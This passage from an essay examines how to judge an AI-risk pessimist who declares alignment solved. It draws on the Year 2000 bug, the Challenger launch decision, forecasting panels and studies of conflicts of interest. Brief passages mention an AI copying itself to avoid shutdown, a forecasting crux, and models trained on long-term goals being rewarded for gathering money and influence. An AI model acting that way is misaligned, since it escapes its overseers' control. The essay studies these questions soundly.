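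De Jager had little to gain from good news, since he made his living speaking and writing about the bug. Some people also attacked him for changing his mind. He acted on his new view by flying from Chicago to London on the last night of 1999, partly to end reporters' questions. In 1995 he would have refused to take that flight, because he expected trouble with fuel supplies and ground services.

The rollover was a test that nobody could postpone. A few systems failed. In Saipan, a display in an Ace Hardware store showed the year 1900, and the company sent a fix to all its stores before midnight reached the United States. But planes kept flying and the power stayed on. Within days of the rollover, IT World Canada reported that de Jager insisted it was too early to declare the threat over, because businesses had yet to run their monthly accounts. He expected only minor faults when they did,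 and no disaster followed.

Some of the evidence came before midnight. De Jager had told the Dutch magazine Computable that he expected the trouble to start during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. The British computer scientist Martyn Thomas, who led repair teams at Deloitte, grew confident because the expected flood of early failures never came, though he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

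De Jager was right to expect no disaster, but the outcome could not show that the repairs were the reason. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, thinks a huge amount of invisible work averted serious trouble, and Thomas (2017) agrees that heroic efforts limited the damage. The astronomer Clifford Stoll thinks the danger was never serious. Both views are probably partly right. The repair teams did find real faults, but the processors caused far less trouble than Giga had feared, and the countries that had alarmed American officials by doing little also avoided a collapse. Any claim that researchers had solved alignment would lead to a similar dispute, and even a long period without disaster might not settle whether they had fixed the danger or overstated it.

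### Morton Thiokol and the *Challenger* launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. NASA knew that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for the launch of *Challenger* the next morning. On the coldest earlier flight, the rings had been at 53°F and hot gas had escaped past some of them. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder rings would be too stiff to seal in time. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

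Testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how that advice changed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Their objection was reasonable, since gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the used boosters, replied that the cold flight had left much more soot behind. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get the relevant data since October.

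Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

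Nobody had produced a new measurement. Mason recalled that the discussion brought out a point they had not made clear earlier, that rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests. But Thiokol already had those results, and by Mulloy's account the tests took place at ambient temperature, so they revealed little about stiff, cold rings. NASA also relied on two tests at 30°F, but these used a special test device rather than an actual booster joint.

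The standard of proof had changed. Lund testified that in its dealings with NASA, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening the managers were instead trying to show that the booster would fail, and when they could not, they gave in. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that they could not have proved the booster would fail, because five of the seals did not fail. Pessimists about AI could face the same reversal. A pessimist who cannot prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone might come to agree that it is safe, even though the lack of proof does not show that it is.

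The managers disagreed with the engineers about how much NASA's reaction had mattered. Mason said it made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. But Lund also said he had never heard such comments from NASA before, and that they made him wonder what he had missed. The Online Ethics Center, which presents Boisjoly's account, suggests that managers feared losing Thiokol's position as the only supplier of the boosters. If NASA's displeasure would have led the managers to approve the launch whether or not the joint was sound, their approval had a likelihood ratio near 1 and gave NASA almost no information about the joint, even if none of them lied.

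NASA treated Thiokol's reversal as if it were informative. Its officials had spent most of two hours questioning the advice to wait. When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol read out the reasons for launching, a NASA manager asked for other comments, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for a written copy, and the call ended about 15 minutes later. In the account the Online Ethics Center presents, Boisjoly says NASA accepted the new advice promptly and without probing discussion, and that he was too upset to remember the invitation to comment.

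Managers above Mulloy did not learn the full extent of the objections before the launch. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about whether ships could recover the boosters' parachutes in bad weather. Mulloy did not mention Thiokol's concern because he considered it resolved. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a worry about the weather and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. The Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts.

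*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff when a booster joint failed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that Lucas ran, says the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Historians can dispute how much blame each manager deserves, but the order of events that night is well established.

### Comparing the withdrawals

| Case | New evidence | Interests of those who withdrew the warning | Who still disagreed | How the claim could be tested |
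|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Three years of experiments and the advice of infection specialists | Freer research, and for some scientists a patent or a company | Outside critics, in public | Studies of K-12, then years of use |
| Year 2000 bug | Repairs under way and few faults in tests | Mostly against withdrawal, since de Jager lived off the bug | Yourdon and others, in public | Early failures in 1999, then a fixed date |
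| *Challenger* | None | An important customer wanted to launch | The company's own engineers, in private | The launch itself |

Whether people could hear from the dissenters mattered more than whether dissenters existed or whether those withdrawing the warning had something to gain. Every case had dissenters, and Berg and Thiokol both had something to gain, but only Thiokol was wrong. NASA's senior officials never heard from the dissenters in their case, whereas anyone in 1999 could read Yourdon's objections in a newspaper. If a safety organisation declared alignment solved, listeners would need to know whether its researchers agreed, and they could not learn that from a statement by its management.

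The clearest difference between the cases is new evidence. Berg and de Jager could both point to things that people had learned since the original warning, while Thiokol's managers had the same data at 11 p.m. as at 9 p.m. The speed of a reversal is a clue to whether new evidence prompted it, since engineers seldom learn anything important about a rocket in half an hour. But a pessimist could also take years to change his mind for no good reason.

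The cases also differ in how much harm a mistake could have done before anyone could correct it. Biologists could start with a weakened strain and relax their rules gradually. Companies could partly test for the Year 2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward. Thiokol's managers had no comparable test of a whole booster at 26°F, and the first real test was a launch with seven people on board. If people get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky thinks, mistakenly declaring alignment solved would probably resemble Thiokol's mistake.

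These cases cannot show how often people are right when they withdraw a warning. Even in a random sample, two correct out of three would be compatible with a true success rate between about 9% and 99%. The three here are famous and well documented, so they are not a random sample, and Thiokol's reversal is famous because the shuttle was destroyed. Before that flight, Mulloy had imposed a formal launch constraint on the boosters because of damage to the O-rings, then waived it for six launches in a row. All six crews came home, and few people outside NASA heard about the waivers.

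## How far worried experts' estimates move without a solution

The closest data on the false-reversal rate come from forecasting panels, in which researchers ask people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and sometimes ask again later. Alignment remained unsolved throughout these projects, so any fall in a worried member's estimate must have had some other cause. Lowering an estimate is a much smaller step than declaring alignment solved, but the panels give some idea of how easily worried people change their views.

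### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting political events a year or two ahead. Participants deliberated in four stages, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

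In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), AI experts and superforecasters ended far apart, and neither group had persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

Their records since then don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared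 later forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than AI experts had. A worried expert therefore had little reason to defer to the superforecasters, who were less worried.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mainly through recommendations from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried members 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each member had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates.

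The sceptics and the worried group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 worried members lowered their estimates and none raised them.

| Estimate at the start | Estimate at the end | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
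| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without wiping people out |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The fate of other human species was a less bleak precedent than expected |
| 21% | 18% | The first estimate had left out regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Nobody mentioned progress on alignment. The member who lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 60% to 30%, a 3.5-fold drop in the odds, did so mostly because of how the public and leading figures had reacted after the release of GPT-4. Someone who saw only the two numbers might have thought this member had learned something reassuring about AI. The member who started at 65% had moved some probability to a different bad outcome, in which AI takes over but people survive, and was perhaps no less afraid of losing control.

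Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much resolving the cruxes would reduce the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried member from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If even a good crux is expected to change the gap so little, a sudden large drop in someone's p(doom) needs an unusually good explanation.

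Another strong crux for the worried group was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The sceptics' strongest crux was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that new information has appeared. Doing so is sensible only if the peer has examined the evidence.

### The newest readings

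The institute started a larger panel in 2025. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel can follow the same people over time, so it is better suited to detecting drift.

In April and May 2026, the panel's members answered a repeated question for the first time, nine months after it was originally asked. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. So most respondents'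 views of AI's importance were fairly stable during nine months of rapid progress, but the question did not directly measure their views of its dangers.

The newest survey on catastrophic risk ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table combines the expert medians for two scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with the overall medians in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

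| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who shared these medians and stopped expecting rapid progress would lower their estimate for 2100 from 10% to 2% without learning anything about alignment. The institute gives no earlier answers to the same question, so this survey doesn't show whether the panel has become less worried. The next survey, which ended in July, covered AI's benefits.

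There is little sign that concern has generally eased since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But people can want a slowdown for many reasons, and even a low probability of catastrophe may be enough.

### What anonymous estimates leave out

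Members of the 2023 project appear in the published report under aliases, so a member who halved an estimate lost no friends or donors and gained no invitations. Anonymity can make answers more honest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that experts rated each of 24 AI risks as more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm, and note that anonymous answers limit the influence of the experts' own interests. But anonymity also removes the personal losses that are supposed to make a public reversal credible.

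It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Yudkowsky would probably be slower to change his estimate than an anonymous panelist because he would have to explain himself to everyone who had relied on his warnings. Someone else might change their estimate faster in public if they expected to be admired for it. The institute also chose worried members who seemed likely to collaborate well, and their median estimate of 25% was far below Yudkowsky's.

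The sample is also too small to show that such reversals are rare. If an estimate falling below 1% counts as the private equivalent of declaring alignment solved, none of the 11 worried members reversed, but at the usual 95% confidence level that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 24%. To show that the rate was below 2%, researchers would need to follow about 149 pessimists and see no reversals. They would need to do so for years, because a pessimist could make the mistake at any point in their career.

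### How experts defend failed forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the 2023 project, had spent decades studying how political experts respond when they turn out to be wrong. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For some forecasts, he asked the experts beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. This let him calculate how much each expert should revise their beliefs once the outcome was known.

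Experts whose forecasts had failed usually changed their views much less than their own earlier answers implied they should. They said the conditions for the forecast had never been met, an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or the predicted event had almost happened. Some said only the timing was wrong. Others argued they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate a threat than to underestimate it. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, resisted changing their views the most.

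Any of these replies may be correct. A warning about smarter-than-human AI has not failed just because weaker AI did no great harm. Yudkowsky stated that limit before the outcome was known, which makes it less suspicious than an excuse first offered afterwards. Scholars who test their theories against a rival's also seldom give them up. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and the rest said it was complicated.

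Such stubbornness supports the idea that pessimists rarely reverse by mistake, though it would also delay correct reversals. But experts use the defences Tetlock described when a belief has visibly failed, and they can also lose a belief gradually without such a failure. Tetlock found that experts misremember their old forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. A pessimist who does the same could change position over several years without noticing.

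### How a belief drifts

A pessimist's estimate may start to fall because of fatigue. After ten years of warning about AI without a catastrophe, he finds it hard to stay frightened. He begins to skip the reports of failed safety tests because they all sound alike. When somebody next asks for his p(doom), he gives a lower number because he feels less worried, then finds a reason for it among the many hopeful results that a busy field produces.

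Part of that fall may be justified. Suppose he once gave a 50% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, spread evenly over the period. After five quiet years, he should put the chance for the remaining 15 at about 43%. If he now says 15%, the quiet years don't explain the rest of the fall. And if he always expected the danger to come after the first five years, when AI would be stronger, those quiet years should not have reassured him at all.

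The people around a pessimist may change too. If the two most worried members of the 2023 group had left on the first day, its mean estimate would have dropped from 28.4% to 20.8% without anyone changing their mind. That is more than it fell during the whole project. Newcomers can have the same effect, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A pessimist who stays in such a group has fewer worried colleagues each year, and he may become less worried himself if he treats their views as evidence.

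People who are less worried also leave safety work, as Garriga-Alonso did when he quit his job. Those who remain are then more worried on average and have fewer colleagues to argue with them, so their continued alarm is weaker evidence that alignment is unsolved. Comparing different panels can mislead in a similar way. AI experts on a 2022 panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and experts on a 2026 panel put it at 5%, but these were different groups, and the later one included economists.

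A stated probability can also change for no good reason. One sceptic in the 2023 project ended with an estimate 100 times the initial one, after a last revision made "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a die with a star on one side and possible stars on three others. Someone might answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. A pessimist who gradually moved from thinking about what could go wrong to what he knew would go wrong might lower his p(doom) just as sharply.

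Small movements of this kind can add up. Suppose a pessimist starts at 25%, and his odds drift up or down at random by a factor of about 1.65 in a typical year, which would take him to 17% or 35% after the first year. Over ten years, he has roughly a 24% chance of dropping below 5% at some point, but only a 12% chance of being there at the end, so a pessimist who has just dropped below 5% might well rise above it again. Among 20 such pessimists, about five would drop below 5% at some point. About as many would rise above 68%, but hardly anyone would notice a pessimist becoming more pessimistic.

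The standard for "solved" can slip even if no probability changes. At first, a pessimist uses the word for systems more capable than people. Researchers cannot test those systems yet, so he works with current models, and each generation passes more of the tests. His colleagues start to call a well-behaved model "aligned", which is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that they mean only that model. When someone eventually asks him whether alignment is solved, he answers for the model he uses every day. He may be 90% confident that it is safe but still only 20% confident about a superintelligence, as he was five years earlier. Hubinger avoided this confusion by praising Claude 3 Opus while insisting that the harder problem was unsolved.

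### Telling drift from learning

The best evidence that a person has learned something is a list, published in advance, of what would change their mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to produce such lists for AI risk by having experts draw a branching diagram of informative future events. Each event needs to be specific enough that an outsider could later tell whether it had happened.

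In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate should fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average 25%, because anyone who expects to become less worried ought to be less worried already. One sceptic in the project raised an estimate after realising that it was likely to go up later. If the worried person announces a fall to 6% and the event has not happened, that event does not explain the change, and listeners should ask what does.

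The answer may still be good, since nobody can list every discovery in advance. The member who reconsidered the fate of other human species had found evidence relevant to an argument they were already using. By contrast, the member who had left regulation out of the first estimate was correcting an omission, and the member who gave no reason left others nothing to check. None of this proves drift, but it does mean that the lower number should influence other people less.

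Some forecasters already check their own past predictions in public. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reviews the predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as predicted, and then gives revised forecasts. These forecasts concern when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether people can control it, but a pessimist could do the same for alignment. A complete series of dated estimates would also show whether the latest one was just another fluctuation.

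A pessimist who declares alignment solved should also answer the original question as it was worded, including the part about systems more capable than people. Otherwise, readers could mistake a lower standard for a discovery. The pessimist should also answer their own earlier objections. For example, if Yudkowsky declared alignment solved, he would have to explain either what was wrong with his argument about experiments on weaker AIs or what kind of evidence had made such experiments unnecessary.

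## What joining a developer and seeking status do to judgement

A new job can change a person's beliefs without giving them any new evidence, and outsiders notice a new job more easily than fatigue or a change of friends. If a longtime pessimist joined an AI developer and then declared alignment solved, many people would attribute the change to the salary. Research on auditors, credit analysts and government lawyers has found that ties to a firm often bias judgement, but some employers seem to prefer people who have been hard on firms like them.

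### Judging on behalf of a client

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential investor in it. Auditors approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when they worked for the company and 21% when they worked for the investor. They had good reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

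If working for a developer raised a pessimist's false-reversal rate by the same proportion, the rate would go from 2% to about 2.8%. The likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier worked example would fall to about 14, and the listener's belief that alignment is solved would reach 61% instead of 69%. This modest discount may be too small, because the auditors' only tie to the client was a line of text, while a pessimist at a developer would have colleagues, a salary and probably shares.

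The same researchers then paid 112 people, mostly in their twenties, to act out the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents wrote down a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Even so, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

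The agents had apparently convinced themselves. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Even an honest pessimist's assurance that a job has not affected their views is therefore weak evidence.

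How the agents were paid made no clear difference to the bias in their private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some earned more when the price suited their client, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards with more business. In a further experiment with flat fees, the sellers' agents still estimated $16.5 million and the buyers' agents $11.3 million, and it did not clearly matter whether they had chatted with their clients first or never met them. But these comparisons involved only about nine agents in each group and a few dollars each. They suggest that taking someone's side is enough to cause bias, but they don't rule out that shares worth millions would add to it.

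The agents on both sides were biased, so critics of the AI companies may be biased too. A researcher at an organisation that exists to warn people about AI has also taken a side, and may be just as unaware of how this affects their judgement. A pessimist who moves to a developer therefore exchanges one source of bias for another, and their earlier view was not necessarily less biased.

Being open about a conflict may not help either. *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* describes an experiment with experienced professional valuers. Disclosing a conflict that favoured the current client made them lean further towards that client. Disclosing an incentive to act against the client also moved their valuations in the client's favour, as if to prove their loyalty. If a convert declares that they work for a developer, listeners learn that they should give the convert's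 judgement less weight, but they have no reason to think the convert has already corrected for the conflict.

### Analysts and lawyers who joined the other side

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and their analysts often leave to work for the firms they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, relative to other agencies' ratings, before they switched jobs. The inflated ratings also became a poorer guide to those firms' credit quality. The analysts did not seem to inflate other firms' ratings, so growing optimism about credit in general does not seem to explain the change. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) also found bias in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations during the year before they joined a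 company they covered.

The prospect of a better job can also make people more careful. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who had rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and the corrections showed how accurate each analyst had been. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 78% more likely to get a job at a big investment bank. Kempf also estimates that a similar-sized rise in an analyst's chance of being recruited improved accuracy by around 40%.

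Kempf's data also show favouritism. Optimism about one bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although general optimism did not improve the chance of a bank job. According to ProMarket, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate during their last year at Moody's. An analyst might therefore work harder for years in the hope of leaving, then rate one firm leniently shortly before doing so.

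Government lawyers provide the best evidence that the prospect of a future job can make someone tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. Those lawyers had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but they were no tougher on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive.

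The difference was clearest among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Future recruits of a firm in the top quarter for such work had obtained 28% more in damages than those of a typical law firm, and were about 7% more likely to have brought in criminal prosecutors or charged the chief executive. This makes sense if a defence firm wants someone who knows how to win these cases. Still, deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers in Washington who later joined specialist firms.

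They also could not see the cases that the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have dropped an investigation, and no court record would show it. This could be why *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described research on whether such moves weaken the SEC as inconclusive.

The incentives of a pessimist who wants a job at an AI developer depend largely on why the developer recruits critics. If it wants people who can find real flaws in its models, the pessimist does better by being a formidable critic than by declaring alignment solved. The reverse is true if it wants to reassure regulators. But a developer can reward accuracy only where it can observe it. It can see within weeks whether a researcher was right about a safety test, much as Moody's could see which ratings needed correcting. Nobody can yet check a claim about superintelligence,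 so on that subject the incentive to be right does less to offset the incentive to please.

The analysts favoured one firm, so bias may be more likely when a pessimist says that one company's method has solved alignment than when they say it is solved in general, which benefits every developer. If the pessimist joined that company six months later, the pattern would resemble that of an analyst who favoured a future employer in their last year at a rating agency. Kempf thinks a narrow ban on moving to firms that an analyst has recently rated would do less harm than a ban on all such moves. A pessimist could adopt the same rule voluntarily by promising not to work for the company whose method they had endorsed.

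### Whether joining changes minds or the less worried join

People who work for developers might be less worried because the job changed their views, or because worried people turned the job down. The difference can be large even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of 100 alignment researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other half put it at 10%. If a developer recruits 10 from the worried half and 30 from the other, the average estimate is 17.5% inside the company and 30% among those who stayed outside.

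An outsider who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that working there makes people complacent, or that the employees have seen something reassuring. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know what each person thought before the offer. They could then compare how much estimates changed among those who accepted and those who declined.

The explanations have different implications for a pessimist's declaration, depending on when it comes.

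| When the pessimist declares alignment solved | If the job changes minds | If the less worried take the job |
|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | Small discount, unless the speaker hopes for an offer | No discount, since the view led to the job |
| After an offer or while employed | Large discount, probably growing over time | Little discount if the speaker was still worried when they joined |
| After leaving | Smaller discount, depending on shares and friendships | Little discount, but check that the optimism does not date from before the job |

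A pessimist who declares alignment solved before getting a job offer from a developer may still be biased. In the studies of analysts, bias appeared while the analysts still worked for their old employers, presumably because they already had the next job in mind. A declaration would be more trustworthy if the pessimist wasn't hoping to work for a developer and stayed away from developers afterwards, but listeners only learn that with time.

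Someone who leaves a developer loses the salary but keeps most of the other influences on their judgement. They may still hold shares, and may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Anthropic used to have secret agreements of this kind but has since dropped them. Former employees' views also don't revert when they leave. In the E-Settle experiments, the agents wrote their private estimates after they had finished advising, and their earlier role still influenced those estimates.

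A former role does not always bias judgement either. The SEC study included a smaller set of lawyers who had come from private law firms, and deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and those of other SEC lawyers. The E-Settle experiments are better evidence of cause because participants did not choose their sides. The lawyers' situation is closer to that of a pessimist with a long career, but they chose to join the SEC, so those most sympathetic to industry may never have applied. Both explanations are probably partly true of AI developers, in unknown proportions.

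### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Few people have described the problem from the inside as fully as Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy and wrote at length about how AI might seek power over people. In November 2025 he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

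He listed several ways the job might distort what he thought or wrote. The company might be an echo chamber, and he thinks people are easily influenced by those around them. A high salary might become hard to give up, and shares might make him reluctant to push for anything that would hurt the business. He might also write less freely. He had agreed to get Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, but he expected informal pressure too, and he knew readers would treat his opinions differently.

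As a precaution, he planned to live in a way that would let him leave, or see the shares lose their value, without hardship. He also planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he would not rule out learning things that brought him closer to his colleagues' views, since he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance. That is reasonable, because we could learn nothing from the opinion of someone who had ruled out changing their mind. It also means that if he does become less worried, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from evidence.

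Carlsmith was no less worried about AI risk when he joined Anthropic. He thought technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem, and working through it in detail had made him more pessimistic. He believed a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or its competitors to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He also believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, which fits the idea that less worried people are more likely to join.

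Some readers could not reconcile this with Carlsmith's decision to take the job. One said the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, accused him of "tying himself in knots" to excuse a decision he knew to be wrong, and wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. In the post, he had answered the main objection by arguing that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that some people could do good there even if it doesn't.

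In the sharpest exchange, a reader asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe would accept shares that would then lose value. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it but also because it would give him security, freedom and the means to help his family. He added that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. He tentatively planned to accept the shares for now, keep discussing the matter, and give them up if his role or the situation changed.

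An Anthropic employee who also held shares thought the shares had a tiny influence compared with being surrounded by colleagues, having a secure and prestigious job, and enjoying being in the know. Someone objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The E-Settle experiments give some support to both views. How the agents were paid made no clear difference, as the employee would expect, but the agents badly underestimated their own bias. If the employee is right, giving up the shares would remove the most visible conflict of interest but not the stronger influences of the job itself.

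Carlsmith left a detailed record of what he believed before he took the job, which readers can use even if the job affects his judgement. If he ever declares alignment solved, they can check whether he says that people got lucky, that weaker AIs did the work, or that his old analysis was mistaken, and then ask what evidence he has for that explanation.

### What employees have felt free to say

Hubinger's case shows that working for a developer does not settle a person's view. He worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and in November 2025 he wrote that alignment remained hard and unsolved, in a piece he had first written for colleagues about a month earlier. He argued that researchers had so far met only the easy version of the problem, because they could still read what the models did and spot misbehaviour directly. He was most worried about training models to pursue long-term goals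 in the real world, such as running a profitable business, because this would reward them for gathering money and influence.

Still, the post is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes the danger seriously, and Hubinger placed himself close to what he called the "Anthropic" view of how hard alignment might be. An employee there can say that the problem is unsolved without contradicting the company, but would find it harder to say that Anthropic should stop. Working at such a company probably pushes people to believe that the problem is hard and that the company is handling it well, and a pessimist could move a long way towards that view before declaring anything solved.

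Hubinger's comparison of Claude 3 Opus's values with a median human's favours his employer, Anthropic, and it drew the strongest reaction. Yudkowsky replied that Claude had covered no more than a millionth of the distance. A listener might suspect Hubinger of bias, but he also knew things outsiders did not, such as how heavily the company still relied on human review to catch problems. Yudkowsky has his own long-held position to defend, so asking who has an interest in the answer can't resolve the disagreement.

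In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, and the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

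The letter shows that people will express concern about their own industry even when it pays them thousands of dollars a month. But they probably sacrificed little by signing it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by thezvi reports that OpenAI issued its own supportive statement. The attack on Hugging Face had shaken the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the letter appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said developers might have to pace their work. The letter's request was also conditional, so people could sign it while thinking that no slowdown was needed yet.

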